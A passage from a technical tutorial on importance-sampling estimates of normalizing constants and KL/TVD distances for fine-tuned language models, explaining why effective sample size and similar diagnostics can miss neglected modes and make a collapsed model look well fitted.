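| 2 or more | 0.5% | 1.05 or more |

The mean of Ẑ equals the true constant, 0.10, but no sample of this size gives an estimate near 0.10. Nine evaluations in ten give half of Z, and the rest give more than five times Z.

### Overestimates are rare, underestimates are not

Markov's inequality limits how often Ẑ can be too high. Ẑ is never negative, so if it reached c times Z in more than a fraction 1/c of samples, those samples alone would push its mean above Z. Therefore

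probability that Ẑ ≥ cZ is at most 1/c

In *Unbiased estimators of partition functions are basically lower bounds*, Grosse (2013) restates this for the logarithm. The chance that log Ẑ exceeds log Z by at least b nats is at most exp(−b), so the chance of an overestimate of 3 nats or more is at most 5%. In the example, Ẑ reaches 5Z in about 9.5% of samples, which is within the limit of 20%.

No such limit applies to underestimates. Suppose the fine-tuned model produced output 4 once in a million draws instead of once in a thousand. The weight of output 4 would rise to 50,000, which keeps the mean of Ẑ at 0.10, but 99.99% of samples of size 100 would miss output 4 and give 0.05. If output 4 had 99% of the target's probability instead of half, nearly every sample would give about 1% of Z.

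No way of averaging the weights, including the median of means, can fix this. Block and Shetty's one-sided estimator, which is designed only to avoid underestimates, would need on the order of 5,000 draws here to guarantee an estimate of at least 90% of Z.

Grosse warns that underestimating Z can make a model look too good when its probability for held-out data is computed by dividing by an estimate Ẑ. The data then look more probable than they are, and the error can be arbitrarily large. Estimates of reverse KL and total variation distance have the same weakness, since both fall when Ẑ falls.

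### The bias of the log constant

The KL estimates use log Ẑ, which tends to be too low because the mean of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the mean (Jensen's inequality).

To find the size of the bias, write Ẑ = Z(1 + δ). The relative error δ has mean 0 and variance χ²(p‖q)/N. For small δ, log(1 + δ) is approximately δ − δ²/2. Taking the mean gives

mean of log Ẑ ≈ log Z − χ²(p‖q)/(2N)

For 1,000 draws from the base model, the bias is about −9/2,000, or −0.0045 nats, much smaller than the standard error of 0.095.

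This approximation requires δ to be small in nearly every sample, so N has to be much larger than the chi-squared divergence. Grosse shows that the bias for a single draw is exactly −KL(q‖p). By Jensen's inequality again, more draws never increase the size of the bias, so for any N it lies between −KL(q‖p) and 0. For the fine-tuned model, the bias is therefore never below −0.685 nats. The approximation gives −125 nats for one draw and −1.25 for 100, while the true biases are −0.685 and −0.46. At 1,000 draws, the approximation and the true bias are both about −0.12.

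Grosse gives an example where the approximation fails. The proposal is a standard Gaussian, and the target is the same Gaussian with 0.1% of its probability moved to a wider one. The two distributions are almost identical, but the wider Gaussian's tails make the chi-squared divergence infinite. The approximation therefore gives a bias of minus infinity, while the true bias is at most 0.001 nats in magnitude.

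The approximation also fails if Ẑ can be zero. With a hard filter and draws from the base model, there is always some chance that no text passes. log Ẑ is then minus infinity, and any chance of this makes its mean minus infinity too. For 100 draws in the example, the chance is about 1 in 40,000, so it has no practical effect there, but when the filter requires a rare word, usually none of the draws pass.

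Adding χ²/(2N) back to the estimate barely corrects it when the sample lacks output 4. The chi-squared divergence has to be estimated from the same weights, which are almost equal in such a sample, so the estimated correction is about zero.

### The estimated distances in the example

The estimates in the next table use the same 100 draws from the fine-tuned model for both Z and the averages. Forward KL is estimated with self-normalized weights, and TVD with the one-sided form.

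| | True value | Output 4 absent (90% of samples) | Output 4 appears once (9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Forward KL | 2.76 | 0.00 | 3.89 |
| Reverse KL | 0.685 | 0.00 | 2.33 |
| TVD | 0.499 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

In most samples, all three distances indicate a perfect fit. Forward KL is the most surprising, because it is supposed to be large when a model misses part of the target. Estimating Z as 0.05 raises −log Ẑ from 2.30 to 2.99. But the draws leave out the one output with a positive log-ratio, so the average of log(P/π) falls from 0.46 to −2.99, and the two terms cancel.

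If output 4 appears once, it has 91% of the total weight and all three distances are too high. Someone who repeated the evaluation ten times would most likely get nine or ten results near zero. If one result was higher, they might discard it as an outlier, even though it came from the only sample that included the half of the target the others missed.

### Why the estimated forward KL cannot exceed log N

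When the same N draws from π supply both Z and the average, the self-normalized forward KL has a floor of 0 and a ceiling of log N. To derive these limits, let vᵢ be the weight of draw i divided by the sum of all N weights. The estimate is

−log Ẑ + Σᵢ vᵢ · log w(xᵢ)

because P(x)/π(x) is the importance weight when π is the proposal. The sum of the weights is N · Ẑ, so w(xᵢ) = vᵢ · N · Ẑ. Substituting this gives

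−log Ẑ + Σᵢ vᵢ · [log vᵢ + log N + log Ẑ]

The vᵢ sum to 1, so log Ẑ cancels and leaves

log N + Σᵢ vᵢ · log vᵢ

The second term is minus the entropy of the normalized weights. Entropy is 0 if one draw has all the weight and log N if all draws have equal weight, which gives the two limits. In the table, the entropy is 0.72 when output 4 appears once, so the result is log 100 − 0.72 = 4.61 − 0.72 = 3.89.

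For the rarer filters, this ceiling is below the true distance. With Khalifa and colleagues' filter for "amusing", the target is 9.7 nats from the base model, but 2,048 draws, the size of their evaluation batches, cannot give a self-normalized estimate above 7.6. Reaching 9.7 takes at least 16,000 draws. (Their own estimates divided by a running Z, so this ceiling did not apply.) An estimate close to log N means that one text has nearly all the weight, and the true divergence may be much larger. A low estimate is harder to interpret, because a perfect model and a model that has lost half the target can both give zero.

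### How scoring a model on its own samples can reward lost diversity

A model's own draws only test the texts that it already produces. Let S be the set of outputs that appear in practice, and s the share of the target's probability on S. The draws then estimate sZ instead of Z. Dividing P(x) by sZ gives the target restricted to S and rescaled to sum to 1, so the estimated distances are distances to this restricted target. For reverse KL, the part left out has a simple form. If π has all its probability on S,

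KL(π‖p) = KL(π‖p restricted to S) − log s

Reverse KL penalizes omissions only mildly. Leaving out half of the target's probability mass adds 0.69 nats, and leaving out nine-tenths adds 2.3. Estimating Z from the model's own samples removes this penalty.

The estimated fit can therefore improve as the model gets worse. Suppose training gradually reduces the probability of output 4 and keeps outputs 2 and 3 in the right ratio:

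| Model's probability of output 4 | True reverse KL | Chance that 100 draws miss output 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.64 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.69 | 90% |

Whenever the draws miss output 4, the estimated reverse KL is zero. Over training, the estimates would rise and then drop to zero at about the point where the model stops producing half of the target. Anyone who chose the checkpoint with the lowest estimated distance would probably pick one from after the drop.

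Comparisons between models go wrong in the same way. The second model from earlier, which gives outputs 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, has a true reverse KL of 0.195. The estimate from 100 of its own draws is within about 0.02 of this, because output 4 appears about 20 times. The original model has a true reverse KL of 0.685, but its estimate is zero in nine samples out of ten, so it appears to be the better model. Using the same estimate of Z for both models would rank them correctly, because the error would then be the same for both.

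Khalifa and colleagues found an extreme case, a model that wrote the same sentence 10,000 times. Every draw has the same weight, so all three distances estimated from those draws would be exactly zero.

### Evidence from samplers with known answers

For most language-model targets, nobody knows the true Z, so such errors are hard to catch. Researchers in statistics and physics also train samplers toward unnormalized targets, and some of their test targets have a known Z.

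Blessing, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond ELBOs*, compared twelve methods on a common set of targets. One target was an equal mixture of 40 Gaussians in 50 dimensions, with a true Z of 1. The simplest method fits a single Gaussian by minimizing reverse KL, and a second method fits a mixture of Gaussians. They report the average log-weight under the model and under the target, which with log Z = 0 gives both true divergences. The last row of this table combines their average log-weight with their error in log Z to give the reverse KL that the model's own draws would have indicated:

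| | Single Gaussian | Mixture of Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| Error in log Z from the model's own draws | 3.66 | 1.72 |
| True forward KL | 164 | 240 |
| True reverse KL | 3.69 | 1.72 |
| Reverse KL from the model's own draws | about 0.03 | about 0 |

The single Gaussian's true reverse KL equals log 40, the value for a perfect fit to one of the 40 components. The mixture's value corresponds to about 7 of the 40. In both cases the fit looked almost perfect on the model's own draws, and the effective sample size, a common check on the weights, was at least 0.997 of its maximum. With 2,000 draws, a self-normalized estimate of the forward KL could not have exceeded 7.6 nats, far below the true values of 164 and 240.

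Samples are more likely to miss part of the target in high dimensions. In two dimensions, the single Gaussian was wide enough to overlap the components, and its own draws gave log Z to within 0.08 nats. Every other method covered all the components. At 50 and 200 dimensions, Blessing and colleagues found mode collapse, meaning that the samples missed whole regions of the target, in all methods except those based on diffusion.

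They also used a target built from a generative model of clothing images in ten classes. The single Gaussian produced images of only one class and the Gaussian mixture covered few classes, but they had the smallest errors in log Z, at 34 and 8 nats respectively. The other ten methods had errors from about 350 to 15,000 nats, even though some covered far more classes. Accuracy on log Z can favour a narrow sampler over a broad one because leaving out nine of ten equally likely classes lowers the estimate of log Z by only 2.3 nats, while a sampler that covers every class imprecisely can have log-weights that vary by hundreds of nats.

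In *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories*, Nicoli, Anders and colleagues (2023) studied a physical system whose target has two equally probable modes that mirror each other. They trained normalizing flows, neural networks that produce samples and give their exact probabilities, and used them to estimate the free energy, −T · log Z, where T is the temperature. The reference values came from long simulations.

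On a lattice of 16 by 8 points, a flow trained on reverse KL found only one of the two modes. Its estimate of the free energy was too high, as expected when the estimate of Z is too low, and the error bars were often too small to see on the plot. One measure of how much of the target the flow missed is the estimate of Z from its draws divided by an estimate from target samples, which tends to be too high. This ratio should be 1 for a flow that covers the whole target, but it was about 0.5. Building the mirror symmetry into the flow solved the problem on this lattice but not on one of 64 by 8 points. Flows trained on forward KL matched the reference on both lattices, but training them took 50 million samples from the target.

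Nicoli and colleagues also work out how likely a sample is to miss the neglected region. If the region has a share s of the target, and the proposal's probability there is ε times the target's, then N draws all miss it with probability

(1 − εs)ᴺ ≈ 1 − εsN, when εsN is small

For output 4, s is 0.5 and ε is 0.002, so the chance of no hits in 100 draws is 90%. It takes about 3/(εs), or 3,000, draws to have a 95% chance of at least one hit.

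An earlier paper on the same kind of system, *Flow-based sampling for multimodal and extended-mode distributions in lattice field theory* (2021), reports a milder version of the problem. Its flows reached both modes but produced some high-weight configurations too rarely. This was not obvious from direct sampling, and diagnosing it required separate validation data from the target.

These results show how large the errors can be, but not how often language models have the same problem. A sampler trained from scratch on its own draws may never find a distant mode. Fine-tuning, however, starts from a base model that gives every text some probability, so a fine-tuned model loses parts of the target when training lowers their probability too far. Both failures produce misleading estimates in the same way.

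### Changing where the draws come from

The remedy is to draw samples from a distribution that covers the missing part, but each distance needs those samples in a different part of its calculation. The table assumes that 100 draws from the fine-tuned model all miss output 4, and that the base-model sample is large enough to give exact values.

| Source of Z | Source of the forward-KL average | Forward KL | Reverse KL | TVD |
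|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Base model | Fine-tuned model | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Base model | Base model | 2.76 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Estimating Z with draws from the base model corrects the estimates of reverse KL and TVD, even though the other draws still miss output 4. Both distances are averages over π, which gives output 4 a probability of only 0.001, so missing it has little effect on either estimate once Z is right.

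The forward KL estimate stays wrong until the draws include output 4, because forward KL is an average over the target and half of the target is still missing from the samples. Self-normalized weights give −0.69, which is visibly impossible because KL can't be negative. Dividing by Z directly would give 0.80, which is more dangerous because it is plausible.

Samples from the base model can also miss part of the target. With a hard filter, the failure is obvious because no samples pass. Zhao and colleagues took a small model that generates children's stories and defined the target as stories that a classifier labels toxic with more than 99% confidence. Estimates of Z from base-model samples generally failed because none met the threshold.

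With a reward target, the failure can go unnoticed. Suppose one text in a million has a reward of 1, the rest have 0, and β is 0.05. Each rare text then has a weight of exp(20), or about 485 million, and Z is about 486. A sample of 10,000 base-model texts misses the rare texts 99% of the time and gives Ẑ = 1, with every weight equal. Sampling from the base model is therefore safest for filters and mild rewards.

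A mixture proposal combines the strengths of both models. One draws half the texts from the base model and half from the fine-tuned model, and computes every weight with the average of the two probabilities:

w(x) = P(x) / [½ · a(x) + ½ · π(x)]

Under the mixture, no weight can be more than twice its value under either model alone. In the example, the weight of output 4 falls from 50 to 1.96. The chi-squared divergence is 9.3, compared with 9 for the base model and 249 for the fine-tuned model. The mixture has no advantage here because the base model is already a good proposal. It helps when passing texts are rare under the base model and the fine-tuned model has learned to produce most of them.

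The weights must use the averaged probability. If each draw's weight instead uses only the probability under the model that produced it, output 4 keeps its weight of 50 whenever it comes from the fine-tuned model. With 500 draws from each model, the fine-tuned half contains no output 4 in 61% of samples, and the combined estimate is then around 0.075. A running average over training has the same weakness, but its early draws come from a model still close to the base and partly make up for outputs missed later.

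A mixture also rarely produces texts that are rare under both models. The "Wikileaks" filter has a Z of 0.000008. If a fine-tuned model lost half of that target, a text from the lost half would appear only about once in 500,000 draws from the mixture.

Exact samples from the target remove the need for weights in the forward-KL average, which becomes a plain average of log(P(x)/π(x)). For a filter, the passing base-model texts are exact samples. For a reward with a known maximum, rejection sampling draws texts from the base model and keeps each with probability

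exp((r(x) − maximum reward)/β)

In the exponential version of the four-output example, this keeps one draw in nine. The acceptance rate also gives Z, which equals that rate multiplied by exp(maximum reward/β).

Zhao and colleagues used such samples to measure both KL divergences for six methods of steering a model toward toxic stories. Here the target weighted each story by the classifier's probability of toxicity, without a threshold. PPO had the lowest reverse KL, at 0.98 nats, but only the third-lowest forward KL, at 1.32. Distributional policy gradient training had a reverse KL of 1.09 and a forward KL of 1.12. An evaluation using only reverse KL would have ranked PPO first, even with the correct Z.

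The difference was larger when the task was to write the 15 tokens that precede a given 10-token ending. Exact samples are easy to get for this task because when the base model generates 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact sample for the ending formed by the last 10. Averaged over 2,000 endings, PPO had a forward KL of 14.1 nats and a reverse KL of 19.4, and distributional training had a forward KL of 4.9 and a reverse KL of 13.3.

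Rejection sampling requires too many draws as the target moves away from the base model. With the 99% toxicity threshold, an exact sample could take hundreds of thousands of draws. When Zhao and colleagues raised the classifier's probability to the tenth power instead, they had no exact samples.

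## Effective sample size and other checks computed from the weights

When exact samples from the target cost too much, people usually judge an importance-sampling estimate by its weights. If a few draws have nearly all the weight, the estimate depends on those few texts, and another sample could give a very different answer. The most common check expresses this as a number of draws, the effective sample size (ESS):

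ESS = [Σᵢ w(xᵢ)]² / Σᵢ w(xᵢ)²

The ESS is N if all N weights are equal and 1 if a single draw has all the weight. With a filter target and draws taken from the base model, every weight is 1 or 0, so the ESS is the number of draws that pass the filter.

### Where the formula comes from

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula to a technical report that Kong wrote in 1992. Kong compared two ways of estimating the average of a function f under the target. One averages f over N exact samples from p, and the other uses N draws from a proposal with self-normalized weights. He defined the ESS as

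N · (variance with exact samples) / (variance with weighted draws)

If weighting makes the variance ten times larger, 1,000 weighted draws are worth 100 exact samples.

Both variances are unknown, so Kong approximated their ratio. Let μ be the true average of f and R(x) = p(x)/q(x). For large N, the error of the self-normalized estimate is close to the average of R(x) · [f(x) − μ] over the draws. Its variance is therefore about

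(1/N) · average under q of R² · (f − μ)²

= (1/N) · average under p of R · (f − μ)²

The approximation then treats R and (f − μ)² as uncorrelated under the target, which splits the average in two:

≈ (1/N) · (average of R under p) · (variance of f under p)

The variance with exact samples is the variance of f divided by N, and the average of R under p is 1 + χ²(p‖q). Dividing gives

ESS ≈ N / (1 + χ²(p‖q))

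The mean square of the weights divided by Z² equals 1 + χ²(p‖q). Replacing the mean square and Z with sample averages gives the formula at the start, so ESS/N estimates 1/(1 + χ²(p‖q)). Elvira and colleagues estimate that thousands of publications use the ESS, but the only derivation they could find of the step that substitutes sample averages was in a 2010 blog post by Robert.

The ESS also gives an estimated relative standard error for Ẑ, because the relative variance of Ẑ is χ²(p‖q)/N:

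√(1/ESS − 1/N)

If 100 of 1,000 base-model draws pass the filter, this is √(0.01 − 0.001), or 9.5%, the correct value for the four-output example.

The expression under the root is also the squared distance between the normalized weights and equal weights of 1/N, so the ESS measures how uneven the weights are. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (Martino, Elvira and Louzada, 2016) develops alternatives from this idea. One is the exponential of the entropy of the normalized weights, which also runs from 1 to N. As the sample grows, its ratio to N approaches exp(−KL(p‖q)) instead of 1/(1 + χ²). For the fine-tuned model in the example, the entropy version approaches 6.3% of N and the ordinary ESS approaches 0.4%, because the KL divergence penalizes a large weight much less than the chi-squared divergence does. For the base model, both approach 10%.

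### What the derivation leaves out

The formula no longer contains f, although the accuracy of an average depends on what one averages. The table gives Kong's ratio without the uncorrelatedness step, for large samples from the fine-tuned model:

| Average to estimate | Exact samples that 1,000 draws are worth |
|---|---|
| Target share of output 4 | 4 |
| Target share of output 2 | 9 |
| A quality score of 1, 0 and 0.6 for outputs 2, 3 and 4 | 2,000 |

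The formula gives 4 in every case. This value is far too low for the quality score because output 4's score equals the target average, 0.6, so its large weight adds no error. The formula can never give more than N, but here the N draws give an estimate as accurate as 2N exact samples would.

Elvira and colleagues list further gaps in the derivation. It ignores the bias of self-normalized estimates, which matters in small samples. It assumes a normalized target and later drops that assumption without revising the earlier steps. It also assumes independent draws from a single proposal, but many users apply the ESS to proposals that change during the run, as in several of the training methods described earlier. In one test with three proposals and a fixed number of draws from each, the formula gave about a seventh of the true value.

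In another test, the target was a standard Gaussian and the proposal was the same Gaussian with its mean shifted. The formula overestimated the true ESS at every shift, and by more as the shift grew. When the proposal was centred correctly but too wide, the formula could underestimate it. Elvira and colleagues use this case to dispute the common belief that a low ESS always means failure.

The formula also doesn't account for whether the texts differ. Resampling the draws in proportion to their weights and then setting all the weights equal makes the ESS N, even if the new sample is N copies of one text. Likewise, a model that wrote the same sentence 10,000 times would have an ESS of 10,000.

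### Why a high value is not evidence of fit

For estimating Z, the identity between ESS/N and 1/(1 + χ²) holds exactly if one knows the true averages. The serious problem is that a sample may not contain the texts that make χ² large. The table shows what 100 draws give in the four-output example:

| | Base model, 10 draws pass | Fine-tuned model, output 4 absent (90% of samples) | Fine-tuned model, output 4 appears once (9%) |
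|---|---|---|---|
| ESS | 10 | 100 | 1.2 |
| Entropy version | 10 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Largest weight's share of the total | 10% | 1% | 91% |
| Estimated relative standard error of Ẑ | 30% | 0% | 90% |
| True relative standard error of Ẑ | 30% | 158% | 158% |

The true ESS/N is 10% for the base model and 0.4% for the fine-tuned model. But the ESS/N estimated from 100 draws from the fine-tuned model is usually nearly 100%, so anyone who chose the proposal with the higher estimate would usually choose the worse one. If exactly one of the 100 draws is output 4, the estimated ESS falls from 100 to 1.2. Even 1,000 draws have a 37% chance of missing output 4, which gives an estimated ESS of 1,000.

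A low ESS is therefore evidence of a problem, but we can't infer a good fit from a high ESS. Two of the samplers that Blessing and colleagues tested had a nearly maximal ESS but missed most of their target.

Whether an ESS is low should be judged by its own value, not by its ratio to N. With 100,000 draws from the fine-tuned model, the ESS is typically around 400, or 0.4% of the sample, but output 4 has appeared about 100 times and the relative standard error of Ẑ is only 5%. Samplers that build texts in stages also use the ESS to decide when to resample, and for that decision the ratio to N is the natural measure.

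### Fitting the tail of the weights

The ESS summarizes the weights in the sample. A more ambitious check uses the largest of them to predict how large the unseen weights might be. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the upper tail. Under this distribution, the probability that a tail weight exceeds the threshold u by more than y is

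(1 + k · y/σ)^(−1/k)

where σ sets the scale and k the shape. Far out in the tail, doubling y divides this probability by 4 if k is 0.5, but only by 2 if k is 1. A larger k therefore means more very large weights. The variance is finite only if k is below 1/2, and the mean only if k is below 1.

The method has four steps:

1. Take the M largest of the N weights, where M is the smaller of N/5 and 3√N. That is 20 of 100 weights, or about 95 of 1,000.
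2. Fit σ and k to these weights, and pull the estimate of k slightly towards 0.5 to reduce noise in small samples.
3. Replace the M weights with M evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, and cap them at the largest original weight.
4. Warn the user if the estimated k exceeds 0.7.

The thresholds come from theory and from simulations:

| Estimated k | What to expect |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Stable estimates, with or without smoothing |
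| 1/3 to 1/2 | Finite variance, but plain averages get noisier as k approaches 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 0.7 | Infinite variance, but usable estimates and error bars after smoothing |
| 0.7 to 1 | Convergence too slow to be practical, and unreliable error bars |
| 1 or more | No finite mean, and possibly a large bias |

If the proposal can produce every text in a finite set, the weights always have a finite mean and variance. The Pareto k check can still be useful in this case, because a distribution with finite variance can behave like one with infinite variance at realistic sample sizes, as the R software guide *pareto diagnostics* notes. The journal version of the Pareto paper (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) describes the estimated k as a diagnostic of the convergence rate in finite samples.

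Smoothing lowers the variance but adds some bias. An older method, truncation, caps every weight at √N times the average weight, which makes all the largest weights equal and biases the estimate downwards. Vehtari and colleagues compared the methods on two exponential distributions whose rates differ by a factor of three. Even with 100,000 draws, the plain estimate of the normalizing constant made large jumps, while the smoothed and truncated estimates were steadier. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) describes the smoothing as importance sampling with a Bayesian prior on the largest weights.

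This prior is reasonable if weights of all sizes occur, so that the moderately large ones indicate how common the very large ones are. Long texts can produce such weights, as in the earlier example where the ratio at each token is 1.3 or 0.7. Among 1,000 texts of 100 tokens, the largest weight is typically more than 100 times the 95th largest. The estimated k is well above 1, so the check gives a clear warning even if the sample contains only a few of the texts that determine the mean.

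In the four-output example, the fine-tuned model's weights instead have a gap, because each is either near 0.05 or equal to 50. A tail fit needs some variation among the ordinary weights, so suppose that the largest of them exceed the threshold by an exponentially distributed amount with mean 0.005. If 1,000 draws miss output 4, the estimated k is about 0.05, well inside the safest range. If output 4 appears once, a maximum-likelihood fit gives a k of about 0.65, still just below the warning level. Smoothing would then replace the weight of 50 with about 0.2, lowering the estimate of Z from 0.10 to about 0.05. Truncation would cut the weight to 3.2 and give a similar estimate of 0.053.

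With 10,000 draws, output 4 appears about ten times and k rises to about 1.2, which triggers the warning. By then the plain estimate of Z has a relative standard error of only 16%. When a few isolated texts have very large weights, treating them as evidence about the target is safer than smoothing them. It is also safer to report the unmodified estimate next to any smoothed one.

Vehtari and colleagues also recommend fitting the tail of f(x) · w(x), where f is the function being averaged. Elvira and colleagues similarly suggest making the ESS depend on f. For forward KL, f is the log-ratio log(P/π), which can be large on the same texts that have large weights.

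### The largest weight's share

Chatterjee and Diaconis object to judging convergence by a variance estimated from the draws. They prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every target and proposal, at which the estimated variance falls below the tolerance with high probability. Some problems need far more draws than that, so they will pass the test too early. The objection is theoretical, because the sample size in the proof is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1.

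The problem appears at ordinary sample sizes in their example, which uses the 100-token binomial texts described earlier. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small up to a million draws, so it was a misleading guide to the actual error. They haven't proved that self-normalized checks such as the ESS fail in the same way, but they expect problems with any check that is itself an importance-sampling estimate, including an estimated KL divergence.

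They propose using the largest weight's share of the total:

Q = (largest weight) / (sum of all weights)

Q can be computed without Z because constant factors cancel. 1/Q is another version of the effective sample size. Chatterjee and Diaconis average Q over repeated samples of the same size and suggest accepting that size if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01.

The reasoning is that when a sample is much too small, its largest weight usually makes up a substantial part of the sum. A larger sample then contains an even larger weight, which again dominates. Once the sample covers the target, the sum keeps growing and no single weight matters much. They prove that Q must be small on average when the estimate has converged. A user of the check needs the converse, that a small Q implies convergence, and for this they have a heuristic argument and a proof for certain models from physics.

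They tried the check on Knuth's problem of counting the paths that cross a 10-by-10 grid without visiting any point twice. The count, about 1.6 × 10²⁴, is a partition function in which every valid path has a score of 1. The average of Q was above 0.2 at 1,000 draws, began to get small around 10,000, and was tiny at 100,000.

They also give a counterexample that is almost identical to the four-output example. The proposal is uniform over a large number of points, and the target has about half of its probability on one of them. With 1,000 points, the density ratio is 500.5 at that point and 0.5 everywhere else, compared with 500 and 0.5 for the fine-tuned model in the four-output example. If the sample is large but much smaller than the number of points, Q is small even though the estimate is wrong.

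Averaging Q over repeated samples helps a little. For 100 draws from the fine-tuned model, Q is 1% in most samples but averages about 9%, because some samples contain output 4. Measuring that average takes many samples, though. Five hundred samples of 100 draws contain output 4 about 50 times, and pooling all 50,000 draws would estimate Z to within about 7%.

None of these checks can detect output 4 before it appears in the sample, because they use only the weights of sampled outputs, and those weights do not depend on whether the filter accepts output 4. Detecting that it is missing requires information from outside the sample, such as draws from the base model.

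### Trading acceptance for accuracy

The weights can also correct the model's outputs. Ordinary rejection sampling gives exact samples from the target by accepting each draw from q with probability w(x)/β, where the cutoff β is at least as large as every possible weight. (This β is unrelated to the β that scales rewards.) For most language-model proposals, nobody knows the largest possible weight, and using a safe upper bound would reject almost every draw.

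Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, allow any positive β. Their quasi-rejection sampler accepts a draw with probability

min(1, P(x)/(β · q(x)))

The probability of drawing a text and then accepting it is q(x) times this, or min(P(x), β·q(x))/β. The accepted texts therefore have the distribution

p_β(x) = min(P(x), β·q(x)) / Z_β, where Z_β = Σₓ min(P(x), β·q(x))

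and the acceptance rate is Z_β/β. A text with a weight below β has its full target score. A text with a weight above β is too rare, because its score stops at β·q(x). Raising β repairs more of these texts but lowers the acceptance rate. The total variation distance between p_β and the target is at most the target probability of texts with weights above β, which is the coverage from the sample-size theory at level β/Z.

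One set of N draws from q gives all the relevant quantities for every β:

Ẑ_β = average of min(w, β)

acceptance rate = Ẑ_β/β

TVD(p, p_β) = ½ · average of |w/Ẑ − min(w, β)/Ẑ_β|

KL(p‖p_β) = log(Ẑ_β/Ẑ) + average of (w/Ẑ) · log max(1, w/β)

One can therefore plot distance against acceptance rate and choose a compromise before generating anything. At one end of the curve, β is so small that the sampler accepts every draw with a positive score, which makes p_β the proposal restricted to those texts. p_β reaches the target at the other end, where β is above every weight.

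The table applies this to the fine-tuned model in the four-output example. The last two columns show the estimates from a sample that does not include output 4.

| β | True acceptance rate | True TVD | True KL(p‖p_β) | Estimated acceptance rate | Estimated TVD and KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.499 | 2.76 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.48 | 1.28 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.5% | 0 |
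| 50 | 0.2% | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |

The true curve shows that rejecting 95% of the draws barely improves the fit, and that an exact match requires rejecting 499 in 500. The estimated curve shows a perfect fit with no rejection.

The acceptance rate is easy to estimate because it is an average of values between 0 and 1 and does not involve Z. Its relative standard error is at most one over the square root of the expected number of accepted draws. The distances to p depend on Z. If the draws miss part of the target, Ẑ is too low and the curve shows the distance to the part they cover.

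Both estimated distances also fall to exactly zero by construction once β reaches the largest weight in the sample, because min(w, β) then equals w for every draw. At that point, the estimated acceptance rate is the average weight divided by the largest weight, a ratio that is never below 1/N. A curve that falls to zero near that rate is therefore not evidence that the sampler matches the target.

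### Results on language-model targets

Eikema and colleagues first tested quasi-rejection sampling on two Poisson distributions with means of 10 and 11. Ordinary rejection sampling is impossible for this pair because the ratio of their probabilities has no upper limit. The estimated TVD of the quasi-rejection sampler fell below 0.0001 while it still accepted a quarter of the draws.

For language models, they used targets in the style of Khalifa and colleagues and estimated each curve from a million draws. On the "Wikileaks" filter, plain GPT-2 gives exact samples, but only about one draw in 10,000 passes. This rate agrees better with the word frequency from Khalifa and colleagues than with the lower one from Go and colleagues. They compared plain GPT-2 with a model trained by distributional policy gradients and with GPT-2 given one of five prompts, such as "Here is what I know about Wikileaks:".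 The trained model was the best proposal, reaching a very low estimated TVD at a higher acceptance rate than filtering GPT-2's outputs. Prompts require no training, but some worked much better than others.

They also reported distances for two other targets, using trained models as proposals:

| Target | Acceptance rate | Estimated TVD | Estimated KL(p‖p_β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts containing "amazing" | 10% | 0.17 | 0.27 |
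| Texts containing "amazing" | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Biographies of scientists, half of them women | 10% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Biographies of scientists, half of them women | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Before any rejection, the biography model wrote about scientists 69.0% of the time and about women 27.3%. At an acceptance rate of 10%, these shares rose to 99.7% and 44.8%, and at 0.1% they were 99.8% and 49.5%.

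These shares are a partial check on the curves. The target's averages are known in advance to be 100% and about 50%, so a sample that missed many of the target's biographies of women would probably give a share well below half. The check cannot detect missing texts if their absence leaves both averages unchanged. For "amazing", it detects nothing, because every text with a positive weight contains the word.

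Eikema and colleagues also checked the predictions from the weights by generating 50,000 texts with the sampler at each of several acceptance rates. The feature averages closely matched the predictions. This confirms the predictions for p_β, but the new texts came from the same proposal and could miss the same part of the target. They also repeated the biography estimates ten times, with a million draws each, and found little variation. If the proposal produces texts from some group at least once in about three million draws on average, ten million draws have at least a 95% chance of including one. Anything the estimates missed is therefore probably rarer than that under the proposal, although it could still have a substantial share of the target.

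Eikema and colleagues compared the sampler with Markov chain methods, which move from one text to another by accepting or rejecting proposed changes. Those methods do not provide the probability of each output, so there were no comparable distance estimates for them. One chain that edited single tokens produced 1,000 copies of the same biography, which was about a scientist who was not a woman. A later journal version, *An Approximate Sampler for Energy-Based Models with Divergence Diagnostics* (Eikema et al., 2022), extends the diagnostics to f-divergences, a wider family that includes KL and total variation distance.

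The evidence is weakest for paraphrasing. The target was GPT-2 restricted to texts whose sentence embedding (a list of numbers representing the meaning) had a similarity above 0.95 with the original sentence's embedding. Proposals were generated by translating the original sentence into German and back. At an acceptance rate of 0.001%, the estimated TVDs for three sentences were 0.20, 0.42 and nearly 0. A million draws contain only about ten acceptances at that rate, so even the acceptance rate could have a relative error of about 30%.

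The paraphrase proposal also chose each token from the 30 most probable ones, so any text containing a token outside those 30 has probability zero. The sampler can never output such texts, so the true TVD cannot fall below their total probability under the target, however large β becomes. Eikema and colleagues prove that their upper bound on the TVD tends to this total as β grows. The total cannot be estimated from the proposal's samples, so the TVD estimate near 0 applies only to paraphrases that the translation model could produce.

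## Bounding the constant from both sides

The weights of sampled texts don't show whether the sample is missing part of the target. A text drawn exactly from the target adds information that the weights lack, because it comes from each part of the target with that part's true probability. With even one such text, we can pair the usual estimate of log Z, which is too low on average, with one that is too high on average.

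### The same log-ratio, averaged under the model and under the target

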